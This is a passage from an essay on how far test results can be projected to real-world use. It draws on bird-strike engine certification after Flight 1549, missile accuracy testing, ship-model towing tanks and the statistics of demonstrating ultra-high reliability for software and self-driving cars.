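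Controlling the test conditions also helps engineers explain a result. If a bird of unknown weight breaks a blade, they cannot tell whether the blade was weak or the bird was heavy. The FAA therefore recommends that engine makers calibrate their test sites so that errors in speed and aim change the critical impact parameter by no more than 10%. It also accepts artificial birds that match real ones in mass, shape and density. These are less realistic than dead birds, but they can be made nearly identical to one another.

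A standard test has the disadvantage of leaving every engine untested in the same conditions. If one of those conditions matters, putting more engines through the test won't reveal the mistake. The test equipment can also make the conditions less realistic, since a cannon close to the inlet may disturb the airflow and make the engine less stable. How much realism to give up depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator who wants to hold all makers to one standard needs reproducibility most, while an airline that wants to know how often its engines will fail needs conditions like those on its own routes.

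### The geese over New York

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), compares it with the engine's certification tests. In 1992 the makers fired seven 1.5-pound birds into an engine of this type, two of them into the core, and in another test fired a single 4-pound bird into the fan. French regulators asked for further testing, so in 1993 the makers ran a test with 2.5-pound birds. After redesigning the core in 1996, they fired two more 1.5-pound birds into it. The engine passed all of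 these tests. Over New York, each engine took in at least two geese of about 8 pounds, at least one of which went into the core. The fans were turning at about 80% of full speed, whereas the rule required the tests to be run at full take-off power.

The obvious difference between the tests and the accident was the weight of the geese, but nobody had claimed that an engine of this size could survive an 8-pound bird in its core. People in the industry and at the FAA told the NTSB that such an engine would be too heavy and lose too much performance to be practical. The forecast of how often geese would strike was not badly wrong either. *US Airways Flight 1549 Ditching on the Hudson River*, Harald Reichel's presentation for the NTSB, pointed out that regulators had not evaluated the bird threat since 1999. When the Aerospace Industries Association group did so after the accident, it found that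 large flocking birds were entering more than one engine at rates not significantly above those predicted. Flight 1549 met a rare danger that the rule largely did not cover, and one such event is weak evidence against the forecast.

The fan speed was a more serious problem for the test. Full power is the hardest condition for the fan blades but not for every part, because a fast fan also flings the bird outwards, away from the core. The NTSB therefore recommended that makers test with the lowest fan speed expected in a climb. In 2012 the association's report still described the medium-bird conditions as "very much the worst of all possible", and inferred that an engine should keep running after at least 90% of bird strikes. That inference is unsound for the core if a slower fan is harsher on it, and the same report recommended a review of the core test.

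The calculations behind the FAA's 2007 rule on large flocking birds also left out power loss from core damage, because the committee that prepared the rule assumed that the main risk was to the fan at high power. The 2012 report argues that the omission probably made little difference, since the core is a small part of the inlet. But the predicted rate of catastrophes was only about 10% below the safety goal, and the report concedes that including core damage might have raised the rate above it.

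### What the regulator changed

The FAA added the climb test in 2023, fourteen years after the accident. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) explains why speed matters. A bird that moves faster spends less time on the fan blades, and a slower fan throws it outwards less strongly, so more of it reaches the core. The slices are also thicker. Each blade cuts off whatever length of bird passes before the next blade arrives, so:

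slice length is proportional to bird speed ÷ fan speed

Raising the airspeed from 200 to 261 knots and reducing the fan speed from full to 82% makes the slice of bird that each blade cuts about 1.6 times as long, since (261 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.6. A wider blade stays in contact with the bird for longer and moves it further from the core. Fan blades have become wider since the FAA introduced the present medium-bird test in 2000, so the test may have become less demanding for the core even though its conditions stayed the same.

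The dispute about speed was therefore easier to resolve than Downer had thought. At 3,000 feet, 261 knots through the air corresponds to 250 knots on the pilot's airspeed indicator, the speed the critics had wanted. The FAA adopted that speed for the core and kept 200 knots for the large birds aimed at the fan. Simulations by at least three manufacturers had helped show how fan speed affects the amount of bird that enters the core.

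Manufacturers contested parts of the new rule. General Electric wanted an exemption for the largest engines, which had no recorded power losses from birds entering the core between 1999 and 2009. The FAA replied that aircraft with those engines made fewer than 2 million flights a year, against 12 to 20 million for engines the size of Flight 1549's, so the record covered too few flights to prove much. General Electric also argued that bird remains in the core after the older test showed that the test had adequately challenged the core. The FAA answered that remains also get there after a bird hits the inlet's lip or the aircraft's nose, and that nobody can accurately measure how much of a test bird went through the core. The FAA had also proposed that manufacturers could combine the old and new tests only if the fan speeds differed by no more than 1%. It raised the limit to 3% after manufacturers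 said the speeds differ by 3 to 5% in ordinary service.

The new test uses a much lighter bird than the geese over New York. Energy is proportional to weight times speed squared, so a 2.53-pound bird at 261 knots has about as much energy as the 4.08-pound bird used to test some larger engines at 200 knots. An 8-pound goose at Flight 1549's speed had about two and a half times as much, so an engine could pass the test and still fail in a repeat of the accident. The rule also applies only to engines whose makers seek approval after it took effect, and the industry group estimated that a new rule takes more than 20 years to have its full effect on the fleet.

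Flight 1549 also exposed a weakness in the approval of the A320 for landing on water. Airbus had relied on more than 200 trials with scale models of two other aircraft, and had assumed working engines and a descent rate of 3.5 feet per second. Flight 1549 came down at 12.5 feet per second, and the average water pressure on its fuselage was about twice the certification value. The NTSB found that the FAA had approved the design without determining whether pilots could meet the assumed conditions without thrust. Losing both engines is a likely reason for landing on water, so assuming working engines excluded one of the cases that mattered most.

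### Missile tests over the Pacific

Engine makers eventually learn how their engines cope with real birds, but designers of intercontinental nuclear missiles have never had a comparable check, because nobody has fired these missiles in a nuclear war. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the resulting arguments in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. Missile accuracy is usually measured by the "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. The US Air Force based its estimates partly on flights from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union.

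The change of route can affect the missile's accuracy. A computer works out the missile's position from instruments that measure its acceleration. These instruments cannot sense gravity, so the computer has to use a model of the Earth's gravitational field, and errors in that model become errors in position. Winds and air density over the target, which also differ between the Pacific and Russia, affect the warhead as it falls.

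The missile and the launch also differed from those in a war. Crews took a missile from its silo, shipped it to California, and replaced the nuclear warhead with a dummy and instruments. They added a charge so that safety officers could destroy the missile if it strayed, and launched it on a planned date. In a war, hundreds of missiles would have had to work at short notice, perhaps with nuclear explosions nearby.

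Supporters of manned bombers were among the first to press such doubts. Senator Barry Goldwater, a general in the Air Force Reserve, said in 1964 that long-range missiles were not dependable, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly rejected the charge. Around 1980, opponents of a new missile, the MX, took up the question of accuracy. J. Edward Anderson, an engineer who had worked on guidance instruments, stressed the danger of bias, meaning a consistent offset from the target, as when every warhead lands within 50 metres of a point 300 metres from the target. Engineers can discover and correct such an offset on a range where they fire repeatedly, but not on a route that no missile has flown. An offset of 300 metres would hardly matter for a warhead aimed at a city, but it could leave a hardened missile silo intact. The objection was therefore strongest against plans to destroy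 Soviet missiles in the ground.

Air Force officers and managers of the missile programmes dismissed these doubts, arguing that the physics of guidance is the same in every direction and that satellites and surveys had mapped the gravitational field well enough. Engineers could also calculate the effect of each known source of error on any route and combine the results. These are good replies if the calculation includes every error that matters. More flights to Kwajalein could not show whether it does, because they would all follow much the same route.

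### The certainty trough

MacKenzie found that doubt about the accuracy figures varied with people's distance from the work. Engineers who worked on the tests had considerable reservations, which they tended to keep private. As Downer summarises the finding, they were sceptical about extrapolating from test flights to a real launch because they knew the assumptions hidden in the tests. People who were committed to the programme and used the figures, but had not produced them, were the most confident. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, there is a dip at the committed users, which MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

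The trough probably arises because doubts about a test don't reach the people who use its results. An analyst who discarded an odd reading remembers doing so, while a manager receives only the final figure. But MacKenzie drew the curve to illustrate what he had heard in interviews, not from measurements, and it does not hold everywhere. Myanna Lahsen (2005) found that some climate modellers were too attached to their own models to judge them well. The bird-strike dispute doesn't fit the curve well either, because pilots rely on engine tests that other people carry out, yet their association was among the critics. Pilots, unlike programme managers, have their own lives at stake if the test is wrong. The trough still gives anyone who relies on a test figure a good reason to ask the people who produced it what they left out.

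Interests influenced the argument about missiles. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, a short commentary on MacKenzie's book, notes that people used uncertainty about accuracy to argue for manned bombers, radio guidance, larger warheads, cancelling the MX, and a more dovish defence policy. They probably took up the doubt because it helped their cause. However, supporters of larger warheads and opponents of the MX wanted very different things, so no single interest explains why they all found the doubt credible.

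Some people also held views that did not suit their position. The guidance engineers had every professional reason to believe in their own work. James Schlesinger favoured more accurate missiles, but as secretary of defense he told senators in 1974 that flights from California did not help much in determining accuracy against Soviet targets. He had a reason to admit this, because he wanted to reassure them that neither side could be confident of a successful first strike. Still, his position alone would have suggested that he would vouch for the missiles.

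Knowing that someone stands to gain from a claim does not show whether the claim is right. General Electric stood to save money from fewer bird tests, and the FAA accepted one of its arguments and rejected others for reasons that outsiders can check. Arctic gravity would likewise have caused an error of a definite size, no matter who stood to gain from it. Since nobody could fly the route, engineers had to estimate the error from physical theory and measurements made for other purposes.

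## When physical theory or known mechanisms support the projection

Shipbuilders also use physical theory to project from tests, but unlike missile designers, they can check the projection on the finished ship's trial run. A shipyard promises that a new ship will reach a certain speed at a certain engine power. It pays a penalty if the ship falls short on the trial, and it may lose the order if it predicts too cautiously. To make the prediction before the ship is built, naval architects tow a model through a tank of water and calculate the ship's resistance from the model's. They can do this because physicists have worked out what a small hull and a large one must have in common for such a calculation to work.

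### Similarity as equal ratios

Two systems with the same shape but different sizes may not behave alike. Sterrett's *Physically Similar Systems*, a history of the concept of physical similarity, recounts Galileo's explanation of why nature produces no giants. A man ten times the normal height, with normal proportions, would weigh 1,000 times as much, but his bones would have only 100 times the cross-section. Each square centimetre of bone would therefore carry ten times the load.

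Galileo also described a small object that does predict a large one. To find the length of a rope that hangs from a ceiling too high to see, someone ties a weight to the rope and sets it swinging, while a friend swings another weight on a thread one braccio long (roughly 60 centimetres). The rope swings 20 times while the thread swings 240 times, so each swing of the rope takes 12 times as long. A pendulum's length is proportional to the square of its swing time, so the rope is 12² = 144 braccia long.

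Dimensional analysis, which studies how the units in an equation fit together, shows why this works. Suppose the time of one swing, T, depends only on the pendulum's length l, the mass of the weight m, and the strength of gravity g. An equation that holds in metres and seconds must also hold in feet and minutes, so its units have to cancel. Only m contains a unit of mass, so nothing can cancel that unit and m must drop out. The units cancel in T × √(g ÷ l) and in no other independent combination, so T × √(g ÷ l) must have the same value for every pendulum.

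The Buckingham pi theorem makes the method general. The American physicist Edgar Buckingham published it in 1914, though others had already proved versions of it. If a physical relation connects n quantities, and measuring them requires k basic units (such as those of mass, length and time), the relation can take the form

F(Π₁, Π₂, …, Πₙ₋ₖ) = 0

where each Π is a dimensionless number, a combination of the quantities whose units cancel. For the pendulum, n is 4 and k is 3, which leaves one number. Engineers do not need to know F. If a model and the real system obey the same relation, and agree on every dimensionless number except the one that the engineers want to predict, they will agree on that one too.

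Dimensional analysis gives similarity an exact meaning that Goodman's criticism overlooked. Sterrett points out in *Similarity and Dimensional Analysis* (2009) that philosophers often take similarity to mean sharing a property, such as being red, while in physics it is a matter of proportion. A photographer and a seal designer may disagree about whether a spray looks like rain, but the ratio between two forces does not depend on their judgment.

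### A ship model at 1:25 scale

For a hull of a given shape, suppose the resistance R depends on the speed V, the length L, gravity g, and the density ρ and kinematic viscosity ν of the water (its viscosity divided by its density). Six quantities and three basic units leave three dimensionless numbers:

- the resistance coefficient, C = R ÷ (½ρSV²), where S is the area of hull under water
- the Froude number, Fn = V ÷ √(gL), which compares inertia with gravity and governs the waves that the hull makes
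- the Reynolds number, Re = VL ÷ ν, which compares inertia with viscosity and governs friction

A model with the same Froude and Reynolds numbers as the ship will therefore have the same resistance coefficient.

A 200-metre ship that travels at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, would have an 8-metre model at 1:25 scale. To keep the same Froude number, about 0.23, the model's speed must fall with the square root of its length, to 10 ÷ √25 = 2 metres per second. But the Reynolds number is about 2 billion for the ship and only 16 million for the model. The model's is 125 times too small because the model is 25 times shorter and 5 times slower.

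Matching the Reynolds number instead would mean towing the model at 250 metres per second, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner. Matching both numbers would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity, and even mercury's is about a ninth of water's. Terziev (2019) observes in *A geosim analysis of ship resistance decomposition and scale effects* that a naval architect can shrink the ship to any convenient size, but the properties of water stay the same.

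The English engineer William Froude found a way round this in the 1870s. He assumed that the friction on a hull equals the friction on a flat plate of the same area, and depends only on the Reynolds number. The rest of the resistance, which comes largely from waves, he took to depend only on the Froude number. Engineers can then subtract the model's calculated friction from its measured resistance, keep the remainder unchanged, and add the ship's calculated friction. In 1954 G. Hughes proposed a refinement, in which the curved shape of a hull increases its friction by a fixed proportion k:

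C = (1 + k) × C(friction) + C(waves)

For the friction of a flat plate, towing tanks use a formula that their international conference adopted in 1957:

C(friction) = 0.075 ÷ (log₁₀Re − 2)²

Suppose the model's measured coefficient is 0.00400 and k is 0.2. The calculation then runs as follows, with all coefficients multiplied by 1,000:

| Part of the resistance | Model | Ship, by Froude's method | Ship, by Hughes's method |
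|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-plate friction, from the formula | 2.77 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Extra friction due to the hull's shape | 0.55 | Left in the remainder | 0.28 |
| Remainder, unchanged from model to ship | 0.68 (1.23 in Froude's method) | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| Total | 4.00 | 2.64 | 2.37 |

Without a correction, the predicted coefficient would be 4.00, more than 50% higher than either corrected figure. Engineers can use theory to identify the mismatch between tank and sea and to calculate most of its effect. But the two correction methods still give results that differ by about a tenth, and dimensional analysis does not show which is better.

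Both methods also rest on assumptions that are only roughly true. Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2022), in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics*, report abundant evidence that Hughes's proportion k changes with the Reynolds number. Waves are also not independent of friction. A theory that ignores viscosity predicts the same wave resistance whether a ship moves forwards or backwards, but for real ships the resistance differs, because turbulence from the front of the hull alters the waves at the back.

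Engineers cover what remains with allowances that they fit to the results of sea trials. These allowances can hide other errors. After shipbuilders replaced riveted hulls with smoother welded ones, predictions from an older formula matched the trials only if engineers entered a very small or even negative allowance for roughness. A hull cannot be smoother than perfectly smooth, so the allowance was evidently compensating for some other error. The conference adopted the 1957 formula partly to avoid such allowances and called it an interim solution, but towing tanks still use it.

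*Assessment of Experimental, Computational, and Combined EFD/CFD Methods for Ship Performance Prediction* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared predictions of engine power with the results of 60 sea trials of 14 cargo ships. In 95% of trials, the standard towing-tank method was accurate to within 11%, computer simulations of the full-size ship to within 13%, and a method that combined model tests with simulation to within 9%. Much of the error came from the trials themselves, since sister ships in the same loading condition could differ by up to 18%. Even an ideal prediction for each design would have had a margin of error of about 7%.

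These results make the methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because Korkmaz first used the same trials to remove each method's typical error. The results are for ordinary cargo ships in calm, deep water, so predicting how a ship will perform in a storm, with two years of barnacles on its hull, requires a further projection.

### Finding the relevant quantities

Buckingham defined similar systems as ones that correspond in their "essential quantities". MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem* likewise begins with variables "that are physically relevant in a given problem". Someone has to list the relevant quantities before the theorem can be applied, and Sterrett accepts that choosing them may take practical, empirical knowledge. A finitist can therefore object that people still have to judge similarity, only now when they choose the quantities instead of when they compare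 the systems.

This objection is correct, but engineers can detect some omissions from the list by checking units. If someone leaves gravity off the pendulum's list, no combination of length and mass gives a time, so a quantity must be missing. Checking units doesn't catch every omission. A pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18% longer per swing than one that barely moves, though Galileo thought the width of the swing made no difference to its timing. The width is an angle, which has no units, so the units still work out when it is left off the list.

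Experiments provide a stronger check. According to NTNU's *General Modelling and Scaling Laws*, the friction coefficient of a smooth flat plate depends only on the Reynolds number, whatever the fluid's type, temperature or pressure. If this is right, measurements with different fluids, speeds and sizes should fall on one curve when plotted against the Reynolds number. In 1914, Thomas Stanton and J. R. Pannell compared air and water in smooth pipes this way, and their measurements fell close to one curve. An unlisted factor that varied between the experiments and had a large effect would have scattered the points.

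When results fall on a single curve, they weaken Downer's argument from endless factors. He is right that testers cannot identify and control every factor, but the curve shows that most of the uncontrolled ones made little difference over the range of the experiments, even if nobody has identified them.

The check still misses a factor that was constant in every experiment. NTNU adds the condition that the fluid must be Newtonian, meaning that the stress in it is proportional to how fast it is being sheared. A few parts per million of certain long-chain molecules barely change the viscosity of water, yet they can reduce turbulent friction by more than half. In some towing tanks, the resistance of a standard model would drop for a time without any evident cause, and researchers eventually attributed this to such molecules released by algae in the water. Staff noticed these "storms", as they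 called them, because they tested the same model regularly. If they had tested only new designs, they could have attributed the lower resistance to a better hull.

### Norton, Cartwright and Steel

Most tests have no such theorem to support them. Three philosophers of science have proposed other grounds for applying a result from one setting in another, and each offers a reply to the finitist.

John Norton argues, most fully in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), that no universal rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones. What makes an inference good is a set of facts about its subject. One of his examples compares bismuth with wax. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can infer that all bismuth does. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, the same inference about all wax is poor. Both arguments have the same form. But bismuth is an element, and samples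 of an element generally have the same melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. (Chemistry also gives a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" for emeralds, since their colour depends on their composition and not on the date.)

On this view, testers never needed the general standard of similarity that a finitist asks for. Facts about water support the projection from towing tank to ship but would not support one about hospital budgets. But people learned those facts by induction too, so each needs support from further facts. Norton answers that the facts of a science can support one another, like the stones of an arch. This is convincing for the viscosity of water, which people have measured in many independent ways. In a field with few established facts, his theory explains why a projection is weak, but a tester can strengthen the projection only by learning more about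 the subject.

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that a good trial of a policy shows only that the policy worked where it was tried. Someone who wants to use it elsewhere must show that it can play the same causal role there, and that the new place has the "support factors", the other conditions the policy needs to work. They discuss a nutrition project in Tamil Nadu, India, that taught mothers how to feed their children and gave them extra food. It appeared to succeed, but a similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided how the family shared its food.

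Both projects fit the description "teach the mother", but only one fit "teach the person who controls the food". People did have to choose between these descriptions, as Barnes would say, but only the second picks out what made the difference, and an anthropologist could have found that out before the project began. Cartwright's approach therefore gives testers a good question to ask about each new setting. It doesn't give them a procedure for finding every support factor, and planners may recognise one only after its absence has caused a failure.

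In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel addresses a problem for any use of a model, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to what a chemical does to people, a toxicologist seems to need to know what it does to people, in which case she wouldn't need the rats. Steel tries to break the circle by comparing mechanisms. The toxicologist first works out, step by step, how the chemical causes harm in the animal. She then compares animals and people only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. Comparing a late step is especially useful, because a difference at an earlier step can affect the outcome only by changing what happens later.

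His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Enzymes in the liver convert it into a compound that binds to DNA. Mice have another enzyme that disposes of this compound quickly, and human livers are more like those of rats at this step. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats are the better guide to humans without feeding aflatoxin to people. Engineers reasoned similarly when they traced a bird's path through a jet engine and found that a slower fan lets more of the bird into the core.

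Steel's method avoids the circle only where partial knowledge of the target is easier to get than the answer itself. It also requires that we know the mechanism well enough to tell where differences are likely, and that no other route to the same harm bypasses the steps compared. Even then, the comparison may show that a substance is dangerous to people without showing how many it will harm, because the size of an effect depends on how strongly each step operates.

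### The objection that engineering works

A practical engineer might think that this debate takes doubt too seriously. Downer discusses two historians of technology with similar views. Walter Vincenti described engineering as a practical discipline concerned more with utility than with truth, and said that philosophical puzzles rarely stop it from achieving its aims. Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer grants that this view has undeniable merit, and mentions pocket-sized supercomputers and rockets that land on barges.

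The objection is strong against general scepticism, because engineers would fail far more often than they do if overlooked factors ruined most projections. But the record of success includes many products that engineers improved after earlier versions failed, so it is a better reason to trust the next version of a familiar design than a machine with no predecessors. Projections can also hold "most of the time" and still fail often.

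Downer replies that a claim of ultra-high reliability is close to a claim of certainty, so small doubts that are harmless elsewhere become important. He thinks it makes little sense for nuclear experts to be only "modestly" sure that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely. A shipyard can cope with a 10% error in predicted power by fitting a slightly larger engine. But if a maker claims that a system will fail once in a billion hours, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an overlooked flaw may matter more than everything the tests measured.

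Tests can miss a failure even when engineers know the mechanism behind it, as happened with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Engineers knew that repeated loading weakens metal, and de Havilland repeatedly pressurised test cabins to check for it. After two Comets broke up in the early 1950s, investigators found that stress had been cracking the cabins at the corners of the windows. Downer writes that the tests missed this because they represented some significant variables imperfectly. For example, the makers had previously overloaded the test cabin to check its strength, which stretched the metal at the most stressed points and delayed the cracks. Aircraft in service had not been overloaded in this way.

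Engineers can sometimes be nearly certain without near-perfect knowledge, though. An engineer can be almost sure that a short stone pillar will hold up a garden bench with only a rough idea of the stone's strength, because the pillar could carry hundreds of times the weight. Wide margins can compensate for errors in the quantities engineers have considered. They help less against kinds of failure nobody has considered, and aircraft designers can't use many wide margins because extra metal adds weight. Downer's reply therefore applies best to machines like airliners and reactors, which must be extremely reliable despite tight design limits or many possible ways to fail.

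A NASA technical memorandum tries to explain why people say they know that many complex systems are safe but readily admit, when an expert challenges them, that they know very little about it. It uses epistemic contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" something depends on the context. On this view, Constant and Downer can both be right, since a passenger can know by everyday standards that a lift is safe while its certifier, held to a stricter standard, does not yet know it. Contextualism does not determine how strict the certifier's standard should be, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

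### Projections without a list

The towing-tank projection is strong because it has several kinds of support. A well-tested theory identifies the relevant quantities, and engineers can use dimensionless numbers to work out which of them the tank fails to match and by how much. They have checked the correction against sea trials of many earlier ships, and the buyer can tolerate the error that remains. The projection is weaker when any of these is missing. For an unusual hull, the trials may include too few similar ships. The missile designers had a good theory, but they had no flights over the Arctic to check their corrections against, and they could tolerate little error.

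Without a theory that lists the relevant quantities, testers cannot measure how far a test is from real use. Sterrett calls it an open question whether the concept of similar systems can apply to fields such as ecology, economics and anthropology. In the budgeting trial, Wickings's team could describe many differences between Southend and another NHS district, but nobody could combine them into a number like 125 or calculate a correction for them.

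Knowing the mechanisms involved can make test results a better guide to performance in use by showing which differences between the two settings to examine first, as it did with the mothers-in-law in Bangladesh. Varying the test conditions can also help. If a system performs equally well in twenty very different districts, whatever varies among them probably matters little, for the same reason that the friction measurements for air and water fell on one curve. Testers who have neither a theory nor a known mechanism must rely on such variety and on counting how often the system fails.

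## How much reliability a failure-free test record can establish

Even a test record with no failures does not show that a system cannot fail. It only makes high failure rates implausible, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed during the test. How low a rate testers can claim depends on how long they tested and how well the tests represented real use. Even when testers draw every test at random from the true operational profile, there are severe limits on how low a rate they can claim.

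### Three divided by the hours of testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If that chance is below 5%, a clean test would be a surprise, so testers can reject any rate that high. The boundary is where e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 ÷ t. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ t

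After 1,000 hours without a failure, testers can claim a rate below 0.003 per hour, or one failure in about 330 hours. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours, they need 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years on one machine. Downer gives 114,000 years, which is a billion hours, but a system that fails once per billion hours on average would have a 37% chance of running that long without a failure, so that test would be weak evidence.

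A large fleet accumulates hours quickly enough to justify a limit as strict as one failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each of an airliner's many critical systems, even if it meets the limit, has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically on at least one of those aircraft.

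Testing several copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

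Some systems are easier to test because they seldom have to act. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might face a real demand once in several years, and engineers can simulate thousands of demands in a day. The same rule applies to demands instead of hours, so 30,000 successful demands support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, while a flight-control computer that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years.

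Faster computers have since extended what simulation can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention a requirement that the protection system of a proposed British reactor fail no more than once in a billion demands. Showing this would take 3 billion tests without a failure. At a tenth of a second per test, about 115 computers could run them in a month. Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has moved the limit on what testing can show, and deny that they ever proposed a fixed one. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests is trustworthy and can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Running more tests also won't show how the system handles a kind of demand that the simulator omits.

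### Driving to a safety record

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. The recent death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. By then, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode.

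The required distance depends heavily on the type of failure. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would support the corresponding claim about injuries. A developer could easily drive that far, but a large fleet is unlikely to do so without an injury.

Even a fleet safer than human drivers could fail a trial that allows no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance. A fleet ten times as safe would still have about a one in four chance of at least one death. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the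 hundred cars.

Jones (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of this argument. Strigini says the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. He says its main assumption is that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If developers update the software halfway through the trial, they are, strictly speaking, starting a new trial of a different system.

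Repairs cause the same difficulty. Engineers normally fix the faults that tests reveal, and a fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain high confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure due to the fix. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In tests of one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

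### What prior belief can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test record. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the prior), then use the results to update those probabilities.

Littlewood and Strigini first work out what the record shows with as little help from the prior as possible. They treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After t hours without a failure, the updated probability density for the rate λ is t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over all possible rates gives

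chance of surviving s more hours = t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for 1,000 more without failing, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for 10,000 more. It would need a record of a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of running for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic. It makes a rate between one and two failures per hour as plausible as a rate between zero and one, and few engineers would submit a system for certification if they believed that. But a more optimistic prior makes little difference unless it is very optimistic. In one worked example, engineers who want a 50% chance that a system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, would need to believe before the test that the chance was already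 46%.

Confidence in a product before testing might come from the company's success with earlier products. If its development method has worked n times out of n, and the engineers knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will work next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar an automatic landing system is to a system that controls an aircraft in flight, and answer that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. Choosing the prior therefore still requires a judgement of similarity, even when the tests are a perfect sample.

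Stating a complete prior is also difficult. An engineer may have good reason to think a system is probably very safe, but no reason to choose one exact distribution over another. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others have developed since about 2010, requires only a belief that the engineer can defend. The engineer then takes the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with that belief would give.

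Suppose a developer wants to show that the death rate of its cars is no higher than the human rate, p. Before any driving, its engineers can defend a probability θ that the rate is at most a tenth of p. The most pessimistic prior puts all of that probability at exactly a tenth of p, and the rest just above p, where the cars are unacceptable but hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones. After t miles without a death:

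odds that the rate is acceptable = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(0.9pt)

With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence requires these distances:

| Probability, before driving, that the cars are at least ten times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Starting from even odds therefore doesn't reduce the driving required below Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Starting from a strong belief in the car's safety does, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief, which must be justified. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this kind of analysis to self-driving cars and likewise found that it can require more or less driving than the classical method.

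Conservative inference is more helpful if engineers have evidence that a program contains no fault at all. Suppose they can defend a 50% probability that it has none. If the program is faulty, it has some unknown chance x of passing the test, and the same chance of passing a second period of equal length. Once the program has passed the test, its chance of surviving the second period is (1 + x²) ÷ (1 + x). This is lowest when x is about 0.41, so the engineers can claim at least 83% whatever the fault might be, compared with 50% under the flat prior. If they began with a 90% probability of no fault, they could claim at least 97%.

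The 50% figure still needs support. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A proof also doesn't cover behavior that the specification leaves out.

Certifiers have long known that their evidence falls short of their targets. The aviation industry's software guidance set no numerical limit for errors left after verification, on the grounds that no available method could support one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting a method that cannot show it. Jetliners have nonetheless been about as reliable as predicted, largely because manufacturers learn from long service with similar designs. According to *Software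 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics also acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The share of use that nobody tested

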